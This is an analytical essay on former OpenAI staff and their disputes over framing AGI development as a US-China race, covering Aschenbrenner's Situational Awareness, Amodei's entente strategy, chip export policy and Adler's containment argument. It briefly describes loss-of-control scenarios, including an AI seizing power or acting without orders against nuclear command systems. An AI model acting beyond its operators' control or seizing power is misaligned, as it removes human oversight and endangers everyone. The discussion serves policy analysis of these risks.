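# Former AI lab staff against the US–China race framing of AGI

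## What the race framing says and who disputes it

The race framing is the view that the United States and China are competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that whichever builds it first will win. Some of its best-known advocates used to work at OpenAI, as did some of its critics. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former safety researcher there, argued in 2024 that the United States must win. Dario Amodei, who was OpenAI's vice president of research before he co-founded its rival Anthropic, wants democracies to stay ahead and advanced chips kept out of China. Steven Adler and Miles Brundage, who worked on safety and policy at OpenAI, left thinking that an all-out race is a bad plan. The two camps hold similar views of the technology. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* calls the control of AI systems much smarter than people an unsolved problem, and Nolan (2025), in *Another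 OpenAI researcher quits*, quotes Adler saying nearly the same. They disagree about what the United States should do about China in the meantime.

### The terms

AGI means AI that can do most intellectual or economically valuable work at least as well as people can. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), Amodei described such a system as one that can do any job a person does remotely at a computer, including tasks that take weeks. Brundage dislikes the term because, as he wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (2024), it suggests a yes-or-no threshold when capabilities arrive by degrees. The race framing is awkward without such a threshold, because it leaves no clear point at which a country has won.

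Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task. Aschenbrenner's example is a workforce of billions of automated scientists, each smarter than any human one, getting through decades of military research in a few years. (The Trump administration uses "Super Intelligence" as a name for all AI. The former OpenAI staff mean the narrower thing.)

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to prevail over all rivals. The technology writer Dan Wang traces the phrase to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a letter that Sam Roggeveen quotes in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*. Wang's examples include an AI that finds a way to cripple an adversary's military command systems over a network.

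Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways people cannot correct. In the extreme case, an AI seizes power. Amodei listed this among the plausible disasters in an essay summarized in January 2026 by Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause harm. Amodei's usual example is a model that guides an unskilled person through biological weapons work that would otherwise require a doctorate in virology. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that, without safeguards, such a model could raise the number of people able to do this work from tens of thousands to tens of millions.

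Which country builds AGI first matters a great deal if the worry is that the Chinese government would misuse it. It matters much less for loss of control, because an American system that nobody can correct is a danger to Americans too.

### Three claims in one word

People who talk about the AI race usually claim that the United States and China are both trying to reach AGI, that the first to reach it wins, and that speed should therefore come before caution. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* attributes the second claim to many American policymakers and think tanks, who expect the first country with something like AGI to use it for strategic gain. Critics dispute different claims, and a critic can reject any one of them while accepting the other two.

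Some critics doubt that China is racing to build AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that China's main national blueprint for AI, the AI+ Initiative, does not mention AGI. A reader could accept this and still believe that building AGI first would matter enormously.

Others doubt that reaching AGI first would settle much. Wang says he is skeptical of the decisive advantage, not of AI itself. He expects Chinese labs to follow closely behind any American breakthrough, and recalls that the United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. Roggeveen adds that it mattered who got the bomb first in the Second World War, but that it is much less clear whether coming second, or even fourth, made a great difference in the Cold War. How much arriving first matters therefore depends partly on which of those two situations the United States and China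 are in. In *Contain and Verify* (2025), Adler asks what happens the day after the United States safely reaches AGI first while China is still building.

The third objection is compatible with most of the race framing. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* accepts that the free world should get powerful AI first, but argues that safety measures affect the speed of AI development so little that it isn't clear whether they help or hurt. Even someone very hawkish on China could hold this view.

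The claim that speed should come before caution doesn't follow from the other two claims alone. It also assumes that caution would use up a meaningful part of the lead and that the winner would stay in control of what it built. These assumptions aren't about China, and both are open to dispute.

The two best-known advocates of an American lead also qualify the speed-first claim. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the China chapter of his essay series, Aschenbrenner wants a long lead partly so that the United States has time to make its systems safer, for instance by delaying six months at a critical moment. Amodei told ChinaTalk, a publication about China and technology, that the standard argument against AI legislation, that slowing down would let China jump ahead, is correct. In the same answer, he said that people must somehow also guard against the systems they build, and he acknowledged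 that his idea for doing both might be futile. By 2026 he had gone further and was calling for binding regulation of AI, modeled on the regulation of cars, aircraft and drugs.

The bluntest version comes from investors and lobbyists. Transformer quotes an essay against safety regulation in which the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen calls Chinese dominance the single greatest risk of AI. In 2024 Andreessen's firm paid for a website warning Californians that SB 1047, a state bill requiring safety tests on powerful models, would give China the lead.

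### How the framing took hold in Washington

Transformer's article is also the most complete short history of the framing. Its author believes that technology companies promoted the race story because they profited from it, but the sequence of events in the article does not depend on that judgment.

The race framing begins in 2017, when China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. American defense circles noticed at once, and a sponsored article by the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS compared the moment to the space race. The same year, according to *New Yorker* reporting cited by Transformer, OpenAI's Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this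 was a sales pitch.

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, reported that the United States was not sufficiently prepared. It called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chip-making machines. Some of the people around the commission went on to shape the policy. Transformer, citing *Wired*, names Jason Matheny, who had worked at the commission, among the officials and researchers behind the October 2022 export controls, which restricted China's access to advanced chips and chip-making equipment.

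ChatGPT came out a month later, when AGI was still a minority interest in Washington. Transformer recounts that over the next two years, the belief spread among officials and advisers that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give the first country to have it a lasting advantage. On those assumptions, denying China chips is the obvious move. Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's 2024 essays are the best-known public statements of this thinking. Axios reporters recalled in January 2025 that all their background conversations with President Biden's senior officials had come back to China.

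After Donald Trump returned to office that month, his administration kept the word "race" but changed what it meant. On his first day, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that came close to American ones at lower cost. The administration's AI Action Plan, published in summer 2025, opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. It calls for fewer regulatory barriers, faster construction of data centers and more government purchases of AI. But several officials behind the policy did not expect AGI soon. For David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, winning meant that the world would run on American technology, and he thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own.

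That is nearly the reverse of the chip policy Amodei wanted, under the same slogan. So an argument against the race *to AGI* could also fail to apply to much of the Trump administration. The administration's contest is closer to what the Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* calls a platform race, in which adoption matters more than the top benchmark score and several competitors can do well.

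### The people

Amodei was the first to leave OpenAI, whose *Organizational update* announced his departure in December 2020. He had spent nearly five years there and helped build the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3. He has said that he and his Anthropic co-founders did not think OpenAI's leaders took the technology's risks seriously enough. Anthropic now competes with OpenAI in developing frontier AI, and in 2026 it repeated as company policy that democracies must lead in AI.

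Aschenbrenner belonged to OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI smarter than its makers. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, allegedly for leaking information, according to a report in *The Information* cited by Gizmodo. In Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, he says he had written a memo about weak security and taken his concerns to the board, and he denies that the document he shared was sensitive. He published *Situational Awareness* that year and then started an investment firm focused on AGI, according to his profile at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024). Transformer reports that the firm manages more than $1.5 billion.

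Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, also left OpenAI in April 2024 (Fortune, 2024). That August, he told Fortune that nearly half of the company's employees who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left.

Brundage worked at OpenAI for more than six years, as a policy researcher, then head of policy research, and finally senior adviser for AGI readiness. Fortune (2024) reported his departure in October 2024. His reasons included wanting to be less biased and finding OpenAI's limits on publishing too tight. He did not leave in anger and still recommended the company as a place to work. He now runs the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), according to Lawfare's *Miles Brundage*.

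Brundage led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which advised the company's executives and board on whether OpenAI was fit to handle increasingly powerful systems and whether the rest of the world was ready to manage them. Brundage said on leaving that OpenAI, the other frontier labs (companies building the most capable models) and the world were all unready, and that OpenAI's leaders would probably not dispute this. The company broke up the team when he left. The team's economists moved to OpenAI's new chief economist, and the other members joined various teams.

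Adler was on that team at the end of his four years at OpenAI, where he also worked on product safety, tests for dangerous capabilities, and ways to prove that an online user is a person, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*. NewsX's *OpenAI researcher resigns, warns labs are taking high-stakes gamble* quotes him saying that he left in mid-November 2024, but he announced it only on January 27, 2025, the day DeepSeek's success rattled American investors. In his post, he called the AGI race "a very risky gamble, with huge downside." He has since worked as an independent researcher and writer, according to Roots of Progress' *Steven Adler*.

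### What former insiders are in a position to know

These former staff are among the best witnesses to how AI companies behave. Adler led the team that tested OpenAI's models for dangerous capabilities. Brundage's teams started the company's program of outside testers and drove the work on its first system cards, the documents that describe a model's risks at release. Adler says that even a lab with good intentions feels pressure to speed up because a rival may cut corners, and he was in a position to observe this at OpenAI.

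But the race he could watch was mostly between American companies. Amodei said in 2025 that, before DeepSeek, the three to five companies able to build frontier models were all in the United States. All five of these people had left OpenAI by then. Applying the lesson about companies to governments is an inference, perhaps a good one, but having worked at OpenAI does little to support it.

They also have some authority on the pace of progress, but it fades after they leave. Brundage wrote in 2024 that there was no large gap between what the labs had and what the public could use, and he expected to lose some access by leaving. Of the five, only Amodei still sees unreleased frontier models as part of his job, but he also runs a frontier company. Aschenbrenner's fund likewise stands to gain if his forecasts come true. The critics have less money at stake, though they aren't wholly independent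 of one another. Brundage thanks Adler in his farewell essay for comments on a draft.

Their careers give them no special standing on Chinese politics. Aschenbrenner concedes that he does not know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions, then argues from its record and advises planning for an all-out Chinese effort. Brundage has the most relevant training of the group, with a doctorate in the social study of science and technology, and has worked at the US Department of Energy, but this does not make him an expert on Beijing. Much the same is true of arms control. Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty would collapse because either side could break out too easily. Brundage thinks cooperation is essential, but admits that there is still no technical way for a party to prove it is complying without giving away its secrets, which is a major obstacle to arms control.

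## The case that America must lead

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which came out in June 2024, is the fullest argument that the United States has to reach superintelligence before China does. It goes roughly like this:

1. AGI could plausibly arrive by 2027.
2. AGI will then do AI research itself, and superintelligence will follow in perhaps a year.
3. A country that has superintelligence a year or two before its rivals (possibly only months before) could defeat them militarily.
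4. China can catch up, by building data centers faster than the United States and stealing American research.
5. A dictatorship with superintelligence would be catastrophic and might be permanent.
6. Only a country with a comfortable lead can afford to slow down and make its systems safe.
7. So the United States should secure its AI labs, build the computing power at home and bring AGI development under a government project.

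Nearly all of this is empirical. AGI could turn out to be further off than Aschenbrenner thinks, or a lead in AI could turn out not to win wars. But the claim about dictatorship combines a prediction about what the Chinese Communist Party would do with a value judgement about how bad that would be. The plan at the end depends on both, so someone who shares all of Aschenbrenner's values could still reject it because they expect AGI in 2050.

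### From AGI to superintelligence

Aschenbrenner arrives at the 2027 date by extrapolating orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases, in the resources that go into AI. The computing power used for training and the efficiency of the algorithms each grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, which together gives a tenfold gain every year, or ten thousandfold over four years. He adds a further allowance for what he calls "unhobbling", such as turning a chatbot into an agent that can carry out long tasks. He reckons that OpenAI's models went from a preschooler's abilities to a smart high-schooler's in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and he expects another jump of that size by 2027. The inputs are fairly easy to measure, but estimating how much ability each tenfold increase adds takes more judgement.

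AGI matters so much to the argument because Aschenbrenner expects it to automate AI research and speed it up. In the *Situational Awareness* chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he estimates that AI companies will have enough chips by about 2027 to run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers. (This assumes, among other things, that a person thinks at about 100 tokens, or word fragments, a minute.) A leading lab in 2024 had a few hundred human researchers. At the human pace of half an order of magnitude a year, a decade of work on algorithms yields a 100,000-fold gain. Aschenbrenner thinks the automated researchers could make the same gain in a year or less.

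This only requires that about a million times more research effort make progress ten times faster. He expects the speedup to be so much smaller than the increase in effort because of bottlenecks. The worst is computing power. The automated researchers would have no more chips for their experiments than people would, but he argues that they would waste less computing power. Colleagues at AI labs agreed with him that a project could usually get by on a third to a tenth of the computing power just by avoiding bugs and pointless experiments. He also concedes that the last tenth of a researcher's job might be hard to automate, and guesses that this would cause a delay of a couple of years.

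Perhaps the most compelling counterargument Aschenbrenner has heard comes from a friend, James Bradbury, who asks why the tens of thousands of academics in machine learning contribute so little to progress at the frontier labs if research effort speeds things up so much. One natural answer, that academics have little computing power, should worry Aschenbrenner because it suggests that chips limit progress more than researchers do. In that case superintelligence would come more slowly after AGI, and a lead of a few months would matter less.

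### What a lead would be worth in a war

Aschenbrenner's main analogy is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops and tanks. But the coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. *Situational Awareness* predicts that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could open an equally large gap in military technology, because automated scientists would do decades of military research in that time.

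Unlike Iraq, China has nuclear weapons, so Aschenbrenner's argument also depends on his claim that superintelligence would defeat a nuclear deterrent. He imagines sensors that find the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones that sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every missile an enemy has. If a country two years behind can still destroy American cities, the lead is not decisive in his sense. This claim about deterrence is also the step in his argument with the least evidence, which is hard to avoid when nobody has built a superintelligence.

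The analogy has a second gap. The coalition had already manufactured its better weapons and trained with them, whereas a lead in AI is at first only a lead in designs. Aschenbrenner expects robots to build the necessary factories very fast, with the economy growing by tens of percent a year. If the lead is only a few months, he relies on weapons that need less manufacturing, such as hacking that shuts down an enemy's forces or small drone swarms that threaten its leaders.

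### How China could catch up

Aschenbrenner did not think China was ahead in 2024 or trying very hard. He rated its models as comparable, at best, to those of second-tier American labs. He expected the Chinese Communist Party to see the importance of AGI once AI companies were worth trillions of dollars and software engineering was becoming automated. His case therefore depends on China being able to start late and still win.

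One way China could win is by outbuilding the United States. The largest training cluster Aschenbrenner foresees would need 100 gigawatts, about a fifth of American electricity production by the figures in his appendix. Over the previous decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. Its chips were worse, but maybe not by enough to matter. Huawei's best AI chip delivered a third to a half of the performance per dollar of an equivalent Nvidia chip, and Aschenbrenner thought a determined government could pay the difference.

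The other way is theft. A finished AI model is a large file of numbers, called its weights, and whoever copies the file has the model. The *Situational Awareness* chapter *Lock Down the Labs* covers both this danger and the theft of algorithmic secrets, the technical discoveries behind a model. Aschenbrenner thinks such secrets could soon be worth as much as a tenfold or hundredfold increase in computing power. By his estimate, export controls had raised Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold, so stolen secrets could help those labs far more than the controls hurt them. Google DeepMind, possibly the most secure of the labs, had placed itself at level 0 on its own security scale. A lab would need level 4 to have a chance against a top-priority effort by the most capable states.

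Aschenbrenner worries most that China will steal an automated AI researcher just before the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves itself. China could then start its own intelligence explosion, however far behind it had been, so he makes security a high priority. Labs complain that strict security would slow them down. He answers that the United States is better off doing research at 90 percent of full speed and keeping it secure than doing it at full speed and having China steal all of it.

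### Why the winner matters

"The torch of liberty will not survive Xi getting AGI first," Aschenbrenner writes near the end of the series. Dictatorships have always been vulnerable to coups and uprisings, because a dictator needs soldiers and police, who can turn on him. A dictator with superintelligence could replace them with robots that always obey. AI could watch each citizen for signs of dissent and detect lies almost perfectly. Aschenbrenner fears that nothing could then end the regime.

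His value judgement is more modest than his rhetoric. He says he believes in democracy because he does not know what the right values are and wants societies that can experiment and correct their mistakes. The former colleagues who disagree with him about China could all accept that. His prediction about the Chinese Communist Party is more open to dispute. He cites its detention of a million Uyghurs, its crushing of Hong Kong and its designs on Taiwan, and infers that it could not be trusted with a decisive advantage over other countries. He allows that it might leave them alone, but doesn't want to bet on it.

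A harder problem for Aschenbrenner is that his argument about robots applies to any government. He cites generals' refusal to follow illegal orders as one safeguard that makes the American state fit to be trusted with superintelligence. Robot soldiers would remove that safeguard in the United States just as they would in China. He does worry that a private company's chief executive could use superintelligence to overthrow the US government, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials of any government AGI project. But he writes much less about how to restrain the project than about why the country needs it.

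### The lead as a safety margin

Aschenbrenner accepts that an American superintelligence nobody can control would be no victory, and treats this as another reason to want a large lead. He expects that at some point in the intelligence explosion the responsible thing will be to pause for, say, six months, or to move much of the available computing power from making AI more capable to making it safe. A country two years ahead could pause for six months and still be eighteen months ahead, but a country two months ahead would end up four months behind. If months can decide everything, the country with the smaller lead won't pause, and both it and its rival will go through the most dangerous period at full speed.

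The *Situational Awareness* chapter *The Project* describes the kind of decision he has in mind. In a hypothetical case, tests of whether the next system can be trusted are ambiguous, and a three-month delay would give more confidence. Then intelligence reports come in that China has stolen the model and started its own intelligence explosion. An American delay would no longer protect anyone from what China does with the stolen model.

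This is the argument that Aschenbrenner's critics most need to answer, because it starts from their own concern. He agrees that close races are dangerous, which is why he wants the United States to have a long lead. To refute him, a critic would have to show that the United States can't get such a lead, that it wouldn't use the lead to work on safety, or that there is a better way to gain time.

I would not grant the point about spending without a fight, and Aschenbrenner gives critics some of the material. A lead allows the leader to slow down, but it doesn't make anyone do so. He expects that competition could push private labs to race through the intelligence explosion, whatever they have promised. Merging them into one project would remove the domestic competition, but he says he isn't confident that a government project would handle the safety decisions well either. (Formal models of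 technology races test whether developers who are ahead really do take more care.)

The argument also depends on how long the lead is. Aschenbrenner gives two years as an example of a healthy lead and says two months leaves no margin. If the real American lead is a few months, by his reasoning the United States is already in the sort of race he most fears, and trying to pull ahead is worth it only if it can gain a lot of time. Trying might also make China speed up, though Aschenbrenner would probably reply that China will do so anyway once it sees what AI can do.

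### The Project and the offer to China

Aschenbrenner's plan is a large government effort that he calls the Project. He predicts it will be under way by 2027 or 2028, with a few hundred core researchers at a secure site and trillions of dollars from Congress for chips and power. He pictures the government working with the labs much as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, without necessarily nationalizing them, perhaps through a joint venture in which the leading labs merge more or less voluntarily. Staff would need security clearances and would accept constant monitoring. The data centers would be in the United States, not in the Middle Eastern dictatorships that were offering to pay for them.

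He says his main claim about the Project is descriptive: a government that understood superintelligence would never leave it to a startup. But he also calls the Project the only sane option, which is a recommendation. A reader could agree that Washington will take over AGI development and still think that would be a disaster.

In "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States develop superintelligence in an alliance with Britain, Japan, South Korea and the NATO countries. His model is the Quebec Agreement, the secret pact under which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb. The United States would offer other countries, including non-democracies, a share of the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise not to attack them with it. In return, those countries would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept rules on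 safety.

*Situational Awareness* proposes offering China a deal, but only once the United States is clearly going to win. The United States would guarantee noninterference in China's affairs and share the benefits in return for nonproliferation and safety norms. Aschenbrenner opposes making a deal while the race is close because he thinks the temptation to cheat would be too strong. The arms control treaties of the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating, whereas a country that secretly broke an AI treaty could gain a decisive advantage within months.

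Aschenbrenner's own deal may not escape this problem, because China would have to trust the promises of a country that was about to be able to destroy its nuclear forces. The period after the Chinese government realized it was losing, but before it had lost, would also be dangerous. Aschenbrenner warns that a country falling behind would have a strong incentive to attack its rival's data centers while it still could, and he hopes the offer would prevent such an attack.

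Much of Aschenbrenner's plan had not happened by May 2026. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a scorecard of his forecasts, Dubach (2026) found no merger of the labs and no democratic coalition, and noted that Washington had loosened its export controls. That doesn't refute a forecast for 2027 or 2028, but loosening the controls goes against his plan. Aschenbrenner wrote in his closing chapter that he had almost certainly got important parts of the story wrong.

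It is unclear whether he has since changed his mind about China. Transformer reports that his investment fund mainly buys into energy companies, chips and data centers, which suggests that he still expects the build-out. But the fund is weak evidence of his views on China, because a person can invest in data centers whether or not they think the United States should negotiate with China. Fortune (2025) found investors who credited his essays and early bets with unusual foresight, and critics who thought his ideas were well packaged and well timed more than new.

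### Amodei's entente

Amodei published a similar plan four months after Aschenbrenner, in an October 2024 essay called "Machines of Loving Grace." Most of the essay is about the good that AI could do, for example in medicine. In the part about world politics, he proposes what he calls an "entente strategy", a name that Transformer traces to a draft from the think tank RAND. A coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly and restrict its rivals' access to chips. It would then use military superiority from AI as a stick and a share in AI's economic benefits as a carrot. The physicist Max Tegmark wrote that the idea was gaining ground among people in national security, AI safety and technology in the United States and allied countries.

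Aschenbrenner and Amodei both expect very powerful AI soon, want democracies to have it first, support export controls, and think a lead should end in some kind of bargain with everyone else. They differ on who would run the effort and what the bargain would be.

Aschenbrenner wants the labs brought into a government project. Amodei, who runs one of those labs, favors an entente, a strategy for governments that leaves open who builds the AI. It does not require the labs to merge or to work for the state.

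Amodei's offer to authoritarian countries is also more ambitious than Aschenbrenner's. According to Transformer, they would become liberal democracies in return for access to AI's benefits, or else face the coalition's stronger military. Amodei's own wording is somewhat softer, though spreading democracy is still part of the aim. The coalition would share the benefits with more and more countries that support its effort to promote democracy, until its adversaries were isolated and better off giving up the competition. Aschenbrenner, whose language about the Chinese Communist Party is much harsher, would promise not to interfere in China's affairs. That might be easier for Beijing to accept, but it would leave in place the regime whose permanence he fears.

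The mixture of threat and reward works only if Chinese leaders believe both. If they expect the coalition to use its military superiority whatever they do, the reward gives them no reason to stop competing. If they think accepting the reward means losing power, they may prefer to risk refusing it. This second problem is worse for Amodei, because the more democracy the bargain requires, the more power those leaders would have to give up.

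By January 2026 Amodei was paying more attention to what the winners might do with AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that it was deeply unclear whether humanity's political systems were mature enough for the power they were about to get. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports his central demand that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. This value judgement limits the dominance strategy, because it means a democracy should refuse to use some methods that would help it win. Later that year he also called for pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast AI advances.

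### Winning by selling

David Sacks defines victory as a world that runs on American technology, which policymakers call diffusion. The United States could achieve this without a decisive advantage, or even AGI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser who worked on the same policy, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong," according to Transformer.

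Most of the disagreement about chips follows from this. Aschenbrenner and Amodei see advanced chips as an ingredient of AGI, so each one that goes to China helps a Chinese lab catch up and shrinks the lead that is supposed to protect everyone. If the contest is over market share, selling chips to China helps the American side, because it brings in revenue for American companies, keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology and takes customers away from Huawei. On this view, export controls give China a reason to build a chip industry that will later compete with America's everywhere else. Nvidia, which makes the chips, has called the controls misguided and argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

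These positions match commercial interests, since Nvidia makes money from selling chips and Anthropic benefits if its Chinese competitors can't get them. But they also follow from different premises about AGI. Selling advanced chips to the main rival is very hard to defend if AGI is a few years away and months of lead are decisive. If AGI is distant and China will eventually make good chips whatever Washington does, it is hard to see what the controls achieve. Aschenbrenner's figures give some support to the Sacks side. He thought China could build good AI chips on its own, and that controls raised its costs without stopping it. He still called the controls prescient, because a delay is valuable if the timeline is short enough.

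Those who argue that America must lead also differ on regulation. After DeepSeek released R1, Sacks said the model showed how competitive the race was, and that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's executive order because the order held back American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. This argument is older than the debate about AGI. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting things like facial recognition would put American companies behind Chinese ones. Meta later funded a group whose chief executive made the same case against state AI laws. Aschenbrenner also doubts regulation, but for nearly the opposite reason. He thinks rules and evaluations will be too slow for an intelligence explosion, and wants the government to take charge directly.

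The case for selling American chips to China depends on the premise that Chinese companies would put less effort into replacing chips they could buy. They might, but the Chinese government could let them buy Nvidia's chips and still pay Huawei to develop its own. China would then get the computing power now and could still end its dependence on American chips later.

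## Steven Adler: being first does not end the contest

Aschenbrenner's plan ends with a deal that China accepts because it has lost. Steven Adler doubts that building AGI first would give the United States such a victory, or that Americans could tell if it had.

Adler's January 2025 post about leaving OpenAI, which Nolan reported, was mostly about companies. He called the AGI race a gamble because, he said, no lab knew how to keep AI working toward human goals, and racing made anyone less likely to find out in time. He called the pressure on careful labs to keep up with careless ones "a really bad equilibrium" that none of them could fix alone. He was "pretty terrified" by the pace, and when he thought about saving for retirement, he wondered whether humanity would make it that far.

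Altman gave him an example that day by responding to DeepSeek's success with a statement that OpenAI would bring forward some of its releases. An earlier release leaves less time for testing, though it doesn't have to mean less testing.

Adler hoped that labs would be candid about what regulation could stop this. In April 2025, in his newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI*, he proposed a minimum testing period for frontier models and argued that minimum safety practices were more likely to work than a "race to the top". A government can impose such rules on every company in its territory, but not on both American and Chinese companies, so the contest with China needed a different answer. He offered one on May 22 in *Contain and Verify*.

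### A contest with no finish line

While on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, Adler often wondered what would happen if the US safely built AGI first and China was still building its own. Unlike in a running race, it matters to the winner when the others finish, because the second country to get to AGI, a year or two later, can do whatever the winner could do on the day it won.

Adler thinks the United States would need to do more than come first. It might need to keep China from ever reaching certain capabilities, which he calls containment. It would also need to be confident that China had stopped trying. Otherwise China might eventually overtake it, or lose control of its own AI in the rush to catch up. He calls the ability to confirm that another party isn't building AGI "verifiable non-development", and says hardly anyone has studied how to do it.

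The policy writer Dean Ball also makes the point about the finish line in Hyperdimensional's *The Bitter Lessons*. He says that the term "space race" made sense because there was a clear goal, landing people on the Moon, and that AI has no such goal. If Brundage is right that capabilities arrive gradually, AGI may not provide one. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which an American company tells the government that it has crossed a threshold it claims is AGI. The participants found that they also had to judge whether technical claims about China's program were true.

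Adler presents all this as a better way to think about the competition. His opening summary doesn't name any essay that argues for dominance, including Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's. Aschenbrenner would agree with part of Adler's view. In *Situational Awareness*, he wants the United States to use its lead and its military power to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world, as it did with nuclear nonproliferation. This is a plan for containment, but he and Adler disagree about whether containment requires a lead.

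### The nuclear example

Adler's main example is AI that can disrupt American nuclear command and control, the systems through which leaders learn of an attack and order a response. If China had an AI that could do this just a small percentage of the time, the United States would have a serious problem, even if American AI could disrupt China's systems much more reliably.

Suppose, for illustration, that the Chinese AI succeeds in 5 percent of its attempts to break American systems, and the American AI succeeds in 90 percent of its attempts to break Chinese ones. The United States is far ahead, but its lead doesn't lower China's success rate, because being able to break China's systems doesn't protect American ones. In ten independent attempts, the Chinese AI would have about a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

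The better American system could add to the danger. If Chinese leaders believed the United States could disable their nuclear forces nine times in ten, they would have a reason to launch early in a crisis or to let junior officers launch without orders.

There are two decent replies to Adler here. First, deterrence makes China very unlikely to try, in peacetime, an attack that has a 5 percent chance of success and could start a nuclear war. His example is more convincing for a crisis in which leaders think war is coming anyway, or for an AI that acts without orders. Second, the United States could use its better AI for defense and push the 5 percent close to zero. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce defenses that good, though he also expects new weapons and new defenses to upset deterrence repeatedly.

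Adler's example therefore depends on a weaker attacker keeping some chance against a stronger defender, and nobody knows whether the attacker would. Specialists also haven't settled the broader question of whether AGI would fundamentally alter the nuclear balance or mainly give destructive capabilities to more actors. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House, considers both possibilities. If AGI mainly spreads destructive capabilities, containing China would leave much of the problem unsolved.

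### Could a lead force China to stop?

Adler grants that getting China to yield might take a dominant lead. He thinks the United States is far from certain to get one, even if it believes it could win the race.

Whether a given lead is enough depends on what the United States would do with it. The online essay *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* challenges supporters of racing to say what that would be. Suppose the United States gets AGI a year before China, and Xi Jinping then declares a national emergency and starts a crash program. The United States could spend the year hacking Chinese AI projects, ask the United Nations to approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland, share its AGI to appease China, or do nothing and enjoy a year of fast economic growth. Hacking on that scale and air strikes both risk war with a nuclear power, sharing gives China the AGI that containment would deny it, and doing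 nothing lets China build its own. The author expects governments to choose some easier stopgap.

The early nuclear age is an uncomfortable precedent for the idea that being first ends the contest. The mathematician John von Neumann favored bombing the Soviet Union while the United States still had its monopoly. The same essay concedes that this could in theory have kept American nuclear supremacy, but says it was never going to happen. Aschenbrenner calls the nonproliferation regime the only path that has worked. But by the time countries signed the Nonproliferation Treaty in 1968, five already had the bomb, including China, which had tested its first in 1964 despite an enormous American lead. The treaty is evidence that great powers can keep most other countries from getting a weapon, but not that one great power can stop another.

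Aschenbrenner would reply that superintelligence is different because it could destroy a nuclear deterrent without heavy casualties, which would make the threat behind containment believable. If he is right, a big enough lead would be sufficient, but the United States would still have to get through the period before it had one. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) share Aschenbrenner's worry that the country falling behind might attack first. Some commentators think that country could disable the leader's AI without starting a full-scale war, though Goldstein and Salib describe this claim as hotly contested.

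Containment would also get harder every year. Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the computing power needed for a given result by about two-thirds annually. At that rate, a forbidden system that takes 100,000 chips to train when containment begins would take about 1,000 of the same chips four years later. A lead would not be enough to prevent this training unless the leader also kept checking for it.

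### Why would China agree?

Adler's essay suggests a reason for China to yield, though one reader who commented on *Contain and Verify* could not think of any. China and the United States would each like the other never to develop certain kinds of AI, so each could get something it badly wants by accepting limits on itself. The side that expects to lose the race has the most to gain from such a trade.

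AI disarmament might still require countries to give up too much. Goldstein and Salib point out that countries that cut their nuclear arsenals can spend the savings on housing or health care. Giving up frontier AI would instead deprive them of medical discoveries and economic growth, because the same general-purpose models have both civilian and military uses. They call AI disarmament a nonstarter for this reason.

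This objection is strong against a ban on all AI above some level of ability. It is much weaker against a ban on AI for attacking nuclear command systems, which wouldn't prevent a cure for cancer. Adler's wording covers both bans. He writes of stopping China from reaching "a certain level of AI capability" and of "some types of AI" that each side wants the other never to have. If dangerous abilities can't be separated from general ones, the narrow ban may not be possible.

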